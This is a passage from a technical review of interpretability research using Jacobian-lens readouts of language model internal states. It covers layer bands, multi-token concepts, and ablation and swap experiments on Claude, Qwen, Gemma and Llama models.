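The Anthropic team repeated the three tasks over many trials. In the category and arithmetic tasks, a trial counted as positive if the target word ranked first in any of 250 cells, one for each combination of ten copied tokens and 25 layers. This criterion is lenient, but the positive rate was approximately zero when the model was given no instruction. When the model was told to think about the target, a substantial fraction of trials were positive, and the fraction was higher in larger models.

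The target appeared in the readouts about as often when the model was told not to think about it as when the prompt merely mentioned it. Calling the target irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often in every model, but did not eliminate it. So an instruction can affect the readouts beyond the effect of mentioning a word, most clearly by making the word appear less often. Nanda was surprised that this worked at all and has no good explanation for it.

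Counting characters was less reliable. For Opus 4.5, 14 to 56 percent of the top-ranked number tokens matched the true line width, depending on the wording.

The team also gave the model two silent tasks at once. When it had to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals, both kinds of word appeared in the same list at the token "ook" and neither appeared at "on". When it had to concentrate on citrus fruits and evaluate 3² − 2, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". Over many trials, the team measured how often one task was in the top 10 at tokens where the other was too. As a control, it compared separate prompts that each contained only one of the tasks.

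| Pair of silent tasks | Both in the top 10 | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts appear at the same position about as often as chance would predict, but other content rarely appears at the same positions as a calculation. Adding a second task also weakens the readout of a calculation more than that of a concept. The calculation's answer reached the top five somewhere in the response on 95 percent of trials when the calculation was the only task, and on 72 percent when the model had a second one.

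#### The same text with different questions

A map also depends on what the model has to do with the text. In one passage, Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a text with fixed-width lines, which requires tracking their length. It broke the line in about the right place, but no number words or two-digit numbers reached the top three anywhere in the prompt. When asked how long the line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered only "F", but numbers appeared at even more positions. Across eleven passages, numbers were almost absent when the model only had to continue the text.

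In the "F" case, the number is never part of the answer, so it is an intermediate result rather than an early version of the output. The first case shows that the model can use information that never appears on the map.

Another experiment shows the opposite, a word that appears in the readouts but does not describe the text. The researchers gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the readouts at the code's tokens. They also measured how closely the rest of the state, outside the J-space, resembled a state produced by real Python, and this hardly changed. They found the same in four categories with 24 texts each. The measure stayed within roughly one standard deviation of its baseline in every category, while real examples of the imagined property moved it by three to six standard deviations.

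### Three bands of layers

The team divides the network into "sensory" layers up to about 33, "workspace" layers from about 38 to about 92, and "motor" layers after that. Of the 25 sampled layers, nine are sensory, fourteen are workspace and two are motor, so the motor band is based on very few measurements.

The division comes partly from comparing lens vectors between layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers agree about which tokens are similar. For each layer $a$, let $G_a$ be the table of inner products between every pair of lens vectors, after subtracting the average vector. Then

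$$\text{CKA}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} G_a[i,j]\,G_b[i,j]}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_a[i,j]^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} G_b[i,j]^2}}$$

If "dog" is close to "puppy" and far from "invoice" at both layers, this raises the CKA between them, even if all three vectors point in new directions at the second layer. Rotating every vector in the same way leaves CKA unchanged, so it ignores the simplest kind of coordinate drift. In Sonnet 4.5, CKA was high within each of three blocks of layers and lower between blocks. The team notes that the change is more gradual in some models, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the large ones, and that sampling only some layers makes it look sharper than it is.

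CKA compares the lens vectors and doesn't reveal what the readouts contain. The team therefore measured several properties of the readouts at each depth.

- Agreement with the next token is near zero in most of the early layers. It rises slowly through the workspace band and steeply at the end.
- Excess kurtosis measures how far a few tokens stand out from the rest. If 99 of 100 tokens score 0 and one scores 10, it is about 95, while for normally distributed scores it is zero. It is near zero in the first third of the network, higher in the middle and lower again in the last few layers.
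- Persistence is how often the same token stays at the top a few positions later, compared with shuffled positions. It is highest in the middle band and falls towards chance at both ends.

Persistence is the most informative measure of how far ahead the content lies. A word that tops the list at several neighbouring positions can't be a good prediction of the next token at all of them. The shuffled comparison also controls for filler words that top the lists everywhere. But Ostrow and colleagues' theory implies that the J-lens responds most strongly to slowly changing content, so some of the persistence may come from the lens. Persistent content can also be a word planned for later, such as the rhyme "fight", which could stay on the list for a whole line.

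The boundary between the workspace and motor bands is gradual. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before the answer, the readout's ranking of ten candidates correlated with their ranking by next-token score, and the correlation grew towards the end of the workspace band. "Soccer" already appeared strongly in the band's last layer. The researchers concede that they drew this boundary somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition of how the two bands differ.

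Later-token content appears in the same middle layers as concepts. "Fight" appeared there, and the learned prompts of Pal and colleagues recovered the token two places ahead best from halfway through GPT-J. Depth can therefore help distinguish next-token content from the other two kinds, but not a planned word from a concept.

#### Whether the early boundary is real

The lack of readable content in the first third of the network could be a fault of the lens, as the Anthropic team acknowledges. For an early layer, the averaged Jacobian has to approximate most of the network, so it might fail to decode concepts that are there.

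To look for a change that doesn't depend on the lens, the team gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another. Before the first layer, each token has a fixed starting vector, its embedding. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a mixture of two embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$, and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the state had moved from the one for pure $B$ to the one for pure $A$:

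$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\langle h_\alpha - h_B,\; h_A - h_B\rangle}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

If the layers passed the mixture on unchanged, an equal mix of two countries would give $s = 0.5$. In the early layers, $s$ changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and jumped between them when the mixture crossed a threshold. The test covered 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences.

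Dehaene and Naccache had proposed experiments of this kind in the first draft of their part of the commentary, because their theory of consciousness predicts an all-or-none transition. The result is decent evidence that something in the model changes around the boundary. But the jump sharpened steadily from about layer 21 to layer 42, so layer 38 is near the end of a long transition. The experiment also tested only the choice between two countries, so it provides little evidence about when the model starts to form more abstract concepts.

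### The bands in other models

Nanda, whose group worked with Qwen 3.6 27B, finds the evidence about the J-space's structure, including the bands, largely plausible. But he is not convinced of every detail and suspects that some findings have other explanations or don't carry over to other models.

An unfinished, informal exploration of Gemma-4-31B found the same three blocks, with the first boundary at layer 25 and a very short last block. The result depended heavily on how effects were measured. In Gemma-4, the rescaling before the unembedding shrinks some entries of the final state about 30 times more than others. Without this rescaling, CKA gave a very different and apparently wrong pattern, because it was dominated by a few directions that had large effects on the final state but little effect on the output. The three blocks appeared once the calculation included the rescaling or left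 out the eight most extreme entries.

Even then, the similarity among the early layers looked suspicious. Their strongest directions each made a tiny change to the scores of a huge number of tokens, many of which never occurred in the test text. CKA counts those changes like any others, although raising the score of a token the model would never write has almost no effect on its output. The exploration therefore used a measure that gives more weight to tokens the model is likely to produce. Its conclusion was that the early block in Gemma-4 is an artefact of the metric, and that the one in Claude probably is too, though there was no way to check Claude.

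Another of the Anthropic team's results makes this objection plausible. In Sonnet 4.5, the early lens vectors occupy only a small part of the space available to them, and vectors confined to a small region can look similar across layers even when the similarity means little. If that explains the similarity, the early layers may not form one coherent stage. The objection doesn't affect the evidence that early-layer readouts are mostly unreadable, or that the next token dominates the readouts near the end of the network.

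Older results suggest a similar late change in a different model with a different lens. In the largest Llama-2 model that Wendler and colleagues studied, the Chinese output word overtook the English one 89 percent of the way through the network. The order matters more than the exact percentage, because the switch may happen at different depths in a single-word translation task and in a map of running text.

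### Selection and chance

Published maps show selected examples. The Anthropic team compared three lenses side by side on six prompts, which it chose to illustrate how the logit and tuned lenses fail. The researchers also report that they cannot make sense of the top tokens at some positions and layers, and that they have not systematically studied how often this happens.

Readers also pick out meaningful words, which stand out among fragments. Showing the top 10 tokens in each of 2,500 cells gives 25,000 entries. If one entry in a thousand fit the reader's interpretation by chance, the reader would have 25 apparent examples. Neighbouring cells are not independent, so a coincidence can fill a patch of the map and look like a pattern. Pinning a token after seeing it on the map makes this selection worse, unless the researcher also pins control words.

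The table of top tokens has the opposite fault of hiding content, because each cell shows only the highest-ranked token. At "ook", the cell can show one fruit when the full list also contains farm animals, and such clusters are visible only in the full list. When the top token changes from "orange" to "edly", the fruit may still be present in the state, because "edly" only has to rank above "orange" to replace it in the table.

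### Text that doesn't name the concept

The copying experiments put a concept into the prompt, which makes it easy to recognise on the map but is of little help in understanding ordinary text. A set of ten prompts in which a user innocently describes something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, is closer to ordinary text. While Claude was still reading the message, "danger", "unsafe", "warning" and "toxic" were at or near the top of its readouts. They typically did not rank that high in the base model, before its training as an assistant. These words aren't in the prompts, but both models brought up related ideas in their replies, so the readouts could be early signs of a reply as well as an assessment of the situation.

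In another set of seven prompts, the user asked the model for an item from a category but told it not to reveal the item yet. The item the model later named typically already appeared in its readouts while it was reading the request. This looks more like later-token content, though the item's place in the text was not yet fixed.

The team also scored readouts in real conversations by taking the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation" across the workspace layers, then subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words. This score doesn't depend on someone noticing a relevant word in the readout. It centred near 1 in ordinary use of Claude Opus 4.6 and was two to three units higher in the highest-scoring safety and capability tests, but only 10 of the 16 tests scored above ordinary Claude.ai conversations. Because the control words are common nouns such as "recipe"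 and "guitar", comparing scores between sets of text is more informative than looking at one score alone.

For ordinary documents, the team's most systematic evidence comes from comparing the direction of each feature with the lens vectors. One feature matched "limit" and "limits" in several languages, and it was active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model was not about to write "limit". After excluding "motor" features, the team found that the share of features that closely matched a few tokens began to rise at the start of the workspace band and peaked at about 15 percent.

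The team counted a feature as motor if the actual next token was among its ten strongest lens tokens in more than 10 percent of its strongest activations. This test removes most features that predict the next token, but it would keep a feature for a word three tokens ahead, so the 15 percent may include features for later tokens as well as concepts.

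## Clusters of tokens within a readout

A single readout can mix next-token, later-token and concept content, so one label for the whole list is often wrong. Each component of a state can raise the scores of a group of related tokens, and what those tokens share is a clue to what raised them. Candidates for the next token share whatever the text requires at that position, such as a part of speech, a language or the rest of a half-written word. Words for one concept share a meaning but often differ in part of speech or language.

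### Words that share a place and words that share a meaning

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has examples of both patterns in single components of a model. These components are features of a transcoder, which is trained to stand in for one of the model's feed-forward networks. Each feature has an input direction, which determines what activates it, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. The Anthropic team applied the J-lens to both directions of three features that help the model translate into French.

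| Concept | J-lens words for the input direction | J-lens words for the output direction |
|---|---|---|
| Water | "water", "água", "aigua", "eau" | "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea" |
| Love | "love", "amor", "romance", "marriage" | "am" in several scripts |
| Game | "game", "play", "spiel" | "j" in Latin, Cyrillic, Arabic and other scripts |

The input words share a meaning but not a spelling, while the output words are spelled alike because they begin the French words "eau", "amour" and "jeu". Someone who saw only the letter "j" in five scripts would not guess that it was related to games.

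The input lists also contained common French words such as "avec" and "dans", which are unrelated to water or love and probably reflect that the text is in French. Such words would be harder to interpret in a readout of a whole state, because they could equally be candidates for the next word of a French sentence.

Words in one family can also be related in ways that the list doesn't show. While Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a line, numbers from "thirty" to "fifty" appeared. These are alternative estimates, and at most one can be right, whereas "orange" and "lemon" are both good examples of citrus fruit. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" belong to one fact, but the list doesn't show how they fit together, a limitation that the Anthropic team acknowledges. Phrases can show more of these relations. At a line of faulty code, the oracle lens for Claude Haiku 4.5 gave "delete keys while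 iterating", which connects an action, an object and a time.

### Ways to separate the families

One can group tokens by how closely their lens vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{\langle v_a, v_b \rangle}{\|v_a\|\,\|v_b\|}$$

With the made-up vectors used earlier, $(1, 0)$ for "dog", $(0.95, -0.3)$ for "dogs" and $(0, 1)$ for "park", the cosine is 0.95 for "dog" and "dogs" but zero for "dog" and "park". Any sensible threshold groups "dog" with "dogs" and leaves "park" alone. But two tokens with a high cosine may mean the same thing or may only fit the same places in a text, so someone still has to read the words in each group to see what they have in common.

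Sparse decomposition removes only some of the repetition in a plain top-$k$ list. When the Anthropic team traced how Sonnet 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, they still had to group several vectors under the intermediate result 21, including those for "twent", "26" and "29". While a concept is still forming, the algorithm can select a close but wrong word, then select the right one only a few layers later. Several words in neighbouring layers may therefore represent one concept at different stages.

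One can remove the most obvious next-token candidates from a readout by comparing it with the model's final output. In their experiments, the Anthropic researchers did not ablate any token among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Applied to a readout, the same filter would remove "edly" at "ook" and keep "orange". It would also keep drafts that later layers discarded and words planned for later in the text, but it would wrongly remove a concept that is also the next word.

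Persistence across positions helps distinguish a concept from a discarded draft, because a fragment that completes a word should drop out of the readout once the word is complete. It can't distinguish a concept from a planned rhyme. Persistence is also more convincing for a family of related tokens than for a single word, which may simply rank high everywhere.

### How many ideas a readout contains

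Dehaene and Naccache (2026) argue in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the typical count of about 25 active lens vectors probably overstates the number of ideas. They suggest the contents may be best understood as a single "state of mind".

The Anthropic team used word lists to measure how many ideas were present at once. Sonnet 4.5 read 80 words separated by commas, and the researchers took a readout at every comma. A word from the list counted as present if it reached the top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at each comma. The number did not grow as the list went on, because all but the last few words dropped out. At layer 79 alone, one or two were present, so different layers evidently hold different words.

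Lists from a single category gave a different result. After the model had read only "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Within the first few items, it contained nearly all of the list's 80 words, including those the model had not yet reached. The researchers conclude that the model was focusing on the shared category, which the readout shows through its members, rather than recalling dozens of separate items.

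The readout changed quickly when the category did. After eight animals, a single colour filled the readout with colour words. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category's words stayed on the readout throughout their block and disappeared within a few words of the start of the next. Individual words lasted long after the model had read them, so the new category, rather than the passing of time, displaced them.

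Dehaene and Naccache summarise these results as one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in all, which change abruptly with the topic. That is a fair reading, but the experiment counted words from a list, which are easier to identify than ideas in ordinary prose. The counts also depend on the cutoff. If each word brings a dozen associated words with it, a top-25 list has room for about two such groups. The Anthropic team found that the main pattern held at other cutoffs, but the exact counts would probably change.

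The lists from one category are also a poor test of whether a readout shows the next few tokens or concepts further ahead. After a comma in a list of animals, the next word is probably another animal, so the animals in the readout that the model has not read are plausible next tokens as well as members of the category. The same applies after the switch to colours. Lists of unrelated words largely avoid this problem, since the words already read do little to predict the next one. The half-dozen words that remain in the readouts for those lists are better evidence that the model holds several concepts at once.

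### Sorting one readout by hand

The sentence about the painting is a good case for sorting because Sonnet 4.5 is copying it, so the rest of the text is known. At "ook", the remaining text is "edly on the wall". The researchers selected the words below from those that appeared at various layers while the model silently evaluated 3² − 2.

Words that match the next token form one group, and words that match a later token form another. A word that matches neither but belongs to something the model is working on counts as concept content.

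| Words | Match in the remaining text | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| "edly" | the next token | next-token content |
| none | "on", "the" or "wall" | later-token content |
| "arithmetic", "math" | none | concept content (the type of task) |
| "nine", "seven" | none | concept content (results) |
| "answer", "equals" | none | unclear |

"Answer" and "equals" could be concepts that belong to the task. But "equals" would also come just before "seven" if the model wrote out the calculation. It may therefore be a draft of text that the model isn't writing, which rules based on the actual text can't detect.

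No word in this readout qualifies as later-token content, but the rhyme "fight" does. The first line of that couplet was "The soldier marched into the night," and the model completed it with "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, "fight" matches a later word, but it also suits a poem about a soldier, so it could appear because of the topic. If "sight" and "light" appeared with it, that would suggest candidates for the rhyme, while "battle" and "war" would suggest the topic. In the earlier couplet about a carrot, "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. They rhyme but have almost no meaning in common, which suggests they were candidates for the same place in the line.

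Words are hardest to sort when they are both the concept and the answer. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 ("big"), and the readouts contained "Chinese", "big", "bigger" and 大. Under the rules, 大 counts as next-token content and "big" as concept content, although both probably express the same idea. Asking for the answer in French would give a clearer result. If "big" remained and "grand" replaced 大, then "big" would look like the concept, and 大 and "grand" would look like upcoming output.

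### Chinese phrases that describe the processing

Some tokens seem to describe what the model is doing with a text. Researchers who studied them informally in Qwen 3.6 27B call them meta-tokens. Most of those they found are Chinese, probably because a single Chinese token can express a whole phrase such as 什么意思 ("what does this mean").

This phrase and three similar ones appeared on poems, jokes, crossword clues and other texts whose meaning or purpose isn't obvious. In one example, they appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line", shortly before "poem" and "song". When the prompt began with "A poem:", words for genres mostly replaced them. Many of the other interesting tokens also appeared at line breaks, commas, the ends of sentences and the markers between chat turns, much like the comments from the oracle lens.

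#### The steering test

To test whether these phrases affect the model's behaviour, the researchers subtracted multiples of the phrases' lens vectors from the residual stream on prompts that contained puns, unfinished rhymes or hints that the user wanted wordplay. For each prompt, they chose the largest multiple that still produced coherent text. As a control, they did the same with a random token's vector. They generated 50 replies per prompt and had a language model judge whether the coherent, relevant ones recognised the pun, rhyme or wordplay.

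Subtracting the meta-tokens consistently made recognition less common, while subtracting the random token had little or no effect. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun on "beat". With the meta-tokens subtracted, it listed the health benefits of eggs instead.

However, removing the state's component along the meta-token vectors, without subtracting more, generally made no difference. The researchers explain this by saying that a lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses, so removing it leaves some of the content behind. Another possibility is that a large subtraction also disturbs related content. Subtracting a random token is a weak control for this, since its vector may have nothing to do with the text. A better control would be to subtract other tokens that rank high at the same positions.

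The test also doesn't show whether 什么意思 represents a concept or a prediction of upcoming text. People often ask what a puzzling line means, so the phrase could plausibly follow one. That may be partly why it is on the list, even when Qwen never writes it.

Another meta-token, 大概率 ("most likely"), appeared on open-ended questions. Across five of these, Qwen committed to a single answer less than 12 percent of the time, but it committed to one much more often after the researchers subtracted the token's vector. Asked where John went when he ran out of pencils, it normally listed several possibilities, but after the subtraction it said he went to the stationery store.

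#### A token that names the method

The token "gcd", for greatest common divisor, appeared on every question about lowest common multiples that the researchers tried. One can calculate the lowest common multiple by multiplying the two numbers and dividing by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, this gives

$$\frac{27 \times 90}{9} = 270$$

The lens vector for "gcd" had no measurable effect on the answer. But the researchers also built a direction for each value of the divisor by averaging the model's states over problems with that divisor. When they replaced the direction for 9 with the one for 3, the model gave 810, which is 27 × 90 / 3. So the "gcd" token did correctly indicate a method the model was using.

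Such cases seem rare. An automated search through 500 to 1,000 samples from each of many collections of text found only a few. Most of the tokens that came up often were easy to predict from the surrounding text. The researchers suspect that the model contains other descriptions of this type that no single token expresses.

### Concepts that need several tokens

A concept that spans several tokens is hard to classify as well as to read. Llama-3.1-8B answers "event horizon" when prompted about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. This is probably the first part of "black hole", which the model has to identify before it can answer, but on its own it looks like an adjective that might come next.

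On 126 questions with a hidden intermediate step, the Anthropic team found that the J-lens did much worse as the hidden concept grew from one token to four. Averaging the scores of a concept's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length, but researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance and run the model a few hundred times for each word.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* proposes a cheaper method, called Concept Lens, in which the model itself suggests the concepts:

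1. Select tokens from the J-lens list as possible first tokens, such as "black".
2. Give the model the original text and one of these tokens, and let it complete the concept. "Black" may become "black hole".
3. In a separate prompt, ask the model to remember "black hole", and follow this with an unrelated sentence about Paris.
4. Average the states over the unrelated sentence and subtract what is there whatever the concept. The remainder is a vector for "black hole".
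5. Translate the vector to the layer being read and compare it with the original state.

If $v_C$ is the translated vector for concept $C$, the score is

$$\text{score}(C) = m\,\big\langle \text{unit}(\text{norm}(J_\ell v_C)),\; \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell) \big\rangle$$

Here "unit" rescales a vector to length 1, and $m$ is the median length of the unembedding's rows. The method scores ordinary tokens on the same scale, so phrases and single tokens can be ranked in one list.

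To check the vectors, the researchers took 500 words that are single tokens and split each into two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". They built a vector from the two pieces and found the closest lens vector among those of the 500 original words. The closest vector belonged to the right word in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases, depending on the model. Methods that used only the lens vectors of the pieces were right in at most 66.8 percent of cases.

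The main test used 2,400 prompts, each with a hidden multi-token concept, on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt counted as a success if the concept reached the top 10 at any workspace layer. On average, Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6 percent of prompts when it started from the J-lens and on 54.5 percent when it started from the R-lens, another method that reads out single tokens. The template lens succeeded on 21.7 percent.

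Most of the failures occurred because the correct concept was missing from the suggested candidates. When the researchers added it, it reached the top 10 on 80.2 to 98.8 percent of prompts, compared with 23.1 to 61.9 percent for the complete method. Given the correct first token, the model completed the concept 89.9 percent of the time, so the usual problem is probably that the right first token was never tried.

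The model is given the original text when it suggests concepts, so it could infer "black hole" from the text even if the state under study did not contain it. The score partly guards against this because it depends on how well the concept matches the state, not on how readily the model suggested it. But all the candidates tend to fit the text, so the method has to distinguish between concepts that are already plausible.

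Some of the phrases it finds resemble Qwen's meta-tokens. In one pair of puzzles, the model answered both times that Noor was the youngest, although one puzzle contradicted itself. The readout included "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one. In another pair, "humour or irony" ranked much higher when a speaker used a phrase sarcastically than when the speaker meant it. These examples support the suspicion that a single-token vocabulary hides many such descriptions. They don't show how common such descriptions are, because they were selected and researchers can adapt the prompt in step 2 to the kind of concept they want to find.

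## What changes when the content is removed or swapped

A readout can contain a word that the model isn't using, such as "Spanish" when Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage. To find out what a word in the readout does, researchers remove content from the model's internal state (ablation) or exchange one concept for another (a swap), then see how the output changes.

Removing or swapping the content that a middle-layer readout shows is a more direct test of the short-horizon view than the readout itself. If the words in the readout are mainly drafts of the next token, removing them should harm next-token prediction in all kinds of text. If removing them harms only answers that need an unspoken step, the words are mainly something else. Those answers are next tokens too, such as "8" after a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The comparison is therefore between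 next tokens that depend on an unspoken step and next tokens that don't.

### Removing the ten strongest words

The broadest ablation experiment comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At every token position, and at every layer in a chosen band, the researchers found the ten most active lens vectors and removed the state's component along each of them. If $d$ is a lens vector rescaled to length 1, this means

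$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, d\rangle\, d$$

The ablation does not remove the ten next tokens that the unmodified model ranks highest. Its light, medium and heavy versions cover different ranges of layers.

Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of the team's 50 two-step questions correctly. Ablation lowered its accuracy considerably, and heavy ablation brought it close to zero. The same procedure changed the next-token prediction much less at most positions in text resembling the model's training data.

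Ordinary prediction survives the ablation partly because the procedure doesn't remove drafts that are still among the model's ten most likely tokens at the last layer, so the most obvious next-token content stays in place. The model's failure on two-step questions is more informative. On the short-horizon view, the removed words are drafts that later layers discard, so removing them should do little harm. Later layers could instead build the answer out of the draft, as "flower" may turn into "花", but such a draft is hard to tell apart from an intermediate result. Later-token content is also an unlikely explanation, since the intermediate concept in these questions never appears in the text.

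As a control, the team removed random directions from the medium band. In a model with 4,096 entries per state, ten random directions contain on average 0.24 percent of the state's squared length, so this kind of control changes very little unless researchers scale it up. The contrast between two-step questions and ordinary text doesn't depend on the control, because the team applied the same ablation to both.

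The team also ran the ablation on fourteen tasks, twelve of which fell into two groups.

| Almost no effect, even with heavy ablation | Scores well below those of unmodified Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | Two-step questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
| Extracting an answer from a passage (SQuAD) | Completing analogies |
| Classifying sentiment | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
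| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) | Translation |
| | Summarization |
| | Writing sonnets |

The team concludes that the model can still parse, classify and extract text, but can no longer form an abstract picture of the context and write something that depends on it. The ablation may also make it harder for the model to find words, as well as to reason. In the tasks on the left of the table, the answer is usually in the prompt or is one of a few labels, while most of those on the right require the model to produce its own words. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but performance dropped only on TriviaQA. In longer texts such as sonnets, errors can also build up from one word to the next, though this doesn't apply to the two-step questions.

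The other two tasks used the same school maths problems (GSM8K), once with the steps written out and once with only the answer. The ablation hurt performance much less when the model wrote out the steps. The team's explanation is that the written steps already contain the intermediate results, so the state doesn't have to hold them. Exempting likely next tokens from the ablation probably helps too, because when the model is about to write "42", the ablation leaves that number in place.

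Ablation did change some predictions in ordinary text. In the team's published examples, these predictions depended on background that the model had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name or the historical setting of a speech. The ablated words often named that background, and without them the model wrote something fluent but generic. These are selected cases, but they show that concept content can also help the model predict the very next token.

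### Ablations on open models

*JLence* looked for the same selective damage in models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and did not find it. In two Qwen2.5 models, removing the most active lens vectors left multi-step reasoning intact or improved it, and an equally large random ablation did at least as much damage overall. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, *JLence* removed 40 fixed directions instead of choosing new ones for each input.

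| Directions removed | Multi-step reasoning | Automatic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From the J-space | −35.6% | −17.4% |
| Random | −31.8% | −42.9% |

In the first row, reasoning is twice as badly affected, which resembles the pattern in Sonnet 4.5. But removing random directions harmed reasoning almost as much, so the result is not evidence that reasoning depends on the J-space in particular. The developer attributes the failure mainly to the size of the models. Removing a fixed set of directions is also cruder than removing whichever ten words are active at each position.

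An ablation can also fail because later layers rebuild what it removed. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied two looped transformers, which pass the state through the same layers several times. In both models, they found readable concepts that changed the answer when ablated or swapped. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and each loop tends to reconstruct the original content, so an ablation has to continue through all the remaining loops. Huginn-0125 repeats a block of four layers sixteen times, and an ablation works only within a window of about two repetitions. Ordinary transformers use each layer once, but their later layers can still recompute a concept from information elsewhere in the state.

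As with Qwen's meta-tokens, removing a lens vector may leave part of the concept behind. Subtracting more of the vector than the state contains can compensate for this, but Nanda notes that it also adds the vector's error to the state. Results from models that process images suggest that one vector per concept is often too few. Huang and Wang found that changing a concept generally affected the answer more when they used directions for a larger set of tokens. Wang and Reid likewise saw no apparent effect until they removed ten directions instead of one. A model that can still do a task after an ablation may therefore still be using the concept.

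These experiments measure whether an answer survives, and not how far ahead the damage reaches. To measure distance, one could ablate a single position $t$ and record the change in loss on the token $k$ places later:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}^{\text{ablated}}(t+k) - \text{loss}^{\text{clean}}(t+k)\right]$$

Removing next-token content should do the most damage at $k = 1$. Removing later-token content should do the most damage a few tokens further on, and removing concepts should do a little damage over a long stretch. In the closest existing measurement, Yan and colleagues compared pairs of positions and found that a state's effect on its own position was especially prominent in the later layers. But they considered small changes in any direction, so their comparison doesn't show how removing the words in a readout affects the loss.

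### Swapping the middle step of a fact

Ablating ten words at once doesn't show which of them mattered. A swap changes one concept and leaves the rest of the state alone. Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors of the original word and its replacement. The procedure first finds how much of each vector the state contains, $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. (Because lens vectors overlap, this gives the two amounts that together come closest to the state.) It then exchanges the amounts:

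$$h' = h + \alpha V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$, and $\alpha$ is the strength, normally 1. In a made-up example, the lens vectors are $(1, 0, 0)$ for "spider" and $(0, 1, 0)$ for "ant", and the state is $(0.8, 0.1, 0.5)$. At $\alpha = 1$, the swap changes the state to $(0.1, 0.8, 0.5)$, leaving the third entry unchanged. At $\alpha = 2$, the state becomes $(-0.6, 1.5, 0.5)$, and its "ant" entry is larger than the original "spider" entry.

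When the Anthropic team replaced "spider" with "ant" at every position of the riddle, Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from "8" to "6". The researchers repeated this with 50 two-step questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category. The top answer matched the replacement in 70 percent of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for Haiku 4.5.

This could happen without any intermediate step. If the lens vector for "spider" points partly towards "8" and the one for "ant" partly towards "6", the swap directly changes a draft of the answer. Nanda considers a version of this for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The direction for Paris might be roughly the direction for France plus one for capital cities. The model could work out "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add them, instead of identifying the country first and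 then looking up its capital.

The Anthropic team tested whether swapping the intermediate concept works only by bringing in part of the answer. If so, it should take effect at the same layer depth as swapping the answer itself. Among the successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Opus 4.5, 21, 42 and 49 influence the answer one after another, at the same depths where they appear in the readouts. Nanda gives this result extra weight because it also held for directions that the team built by averaging states, without the lens.

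Nanda's own group got different results from swaps in Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping the intermediate at first seemed to have a weak effect, but on closer examination, swapping the answer "strictly dominate[d]" it. The next-token account predicts this. If the readout is a draft of the answer, changing the draft should work best, and changing a related word should work only as far as it resembles the answer. Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy. The group had to choose questions that Qwen could answer without writing out its reasoning, and these included pairs such as France and Paris, where the parallel explanation is plausible. He may be right, but he offered this explanation after the result, and confirming it would require a test with less closely related pairs. The swaps did work on multilingual prompts and misspelled words.

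#### Forwarding an answer or using a concept

An ordinary swap often doesn't show whether a model uses the new content or only passes on an answer that came with it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a test in which these two possibilities lead to different answers. In their example, one module has information about who holds each object, the other has information about where each person is, and the question is where the football is.

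- In the original text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital.
- In a second text, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

The researchers copy the first module's message from the second text into the original one. If the other module doesn't use the message, it outputs "room". If it forwards a finished answer from the second text, it outputs "kitchen". It outputs "hospital" only if the message contains the information that Bill has the football and the module looks up Bill in its own memory.

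The test was correct in all 4,096 cases with small networks that He and Wu had built either to forward answers or to combine information. In a language model with 6.9 million parameters, whose modules can communicate only through a shared workspace, copying a message led to the combined answer 97 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent without the copy. When He and Wu gave some models a second route between the modules, cutting off the workspace did so little damage that the workspace seemed nearly unnecessary. The copied messages showed that these models were still using it, so an ablation can miss content that a model uses.

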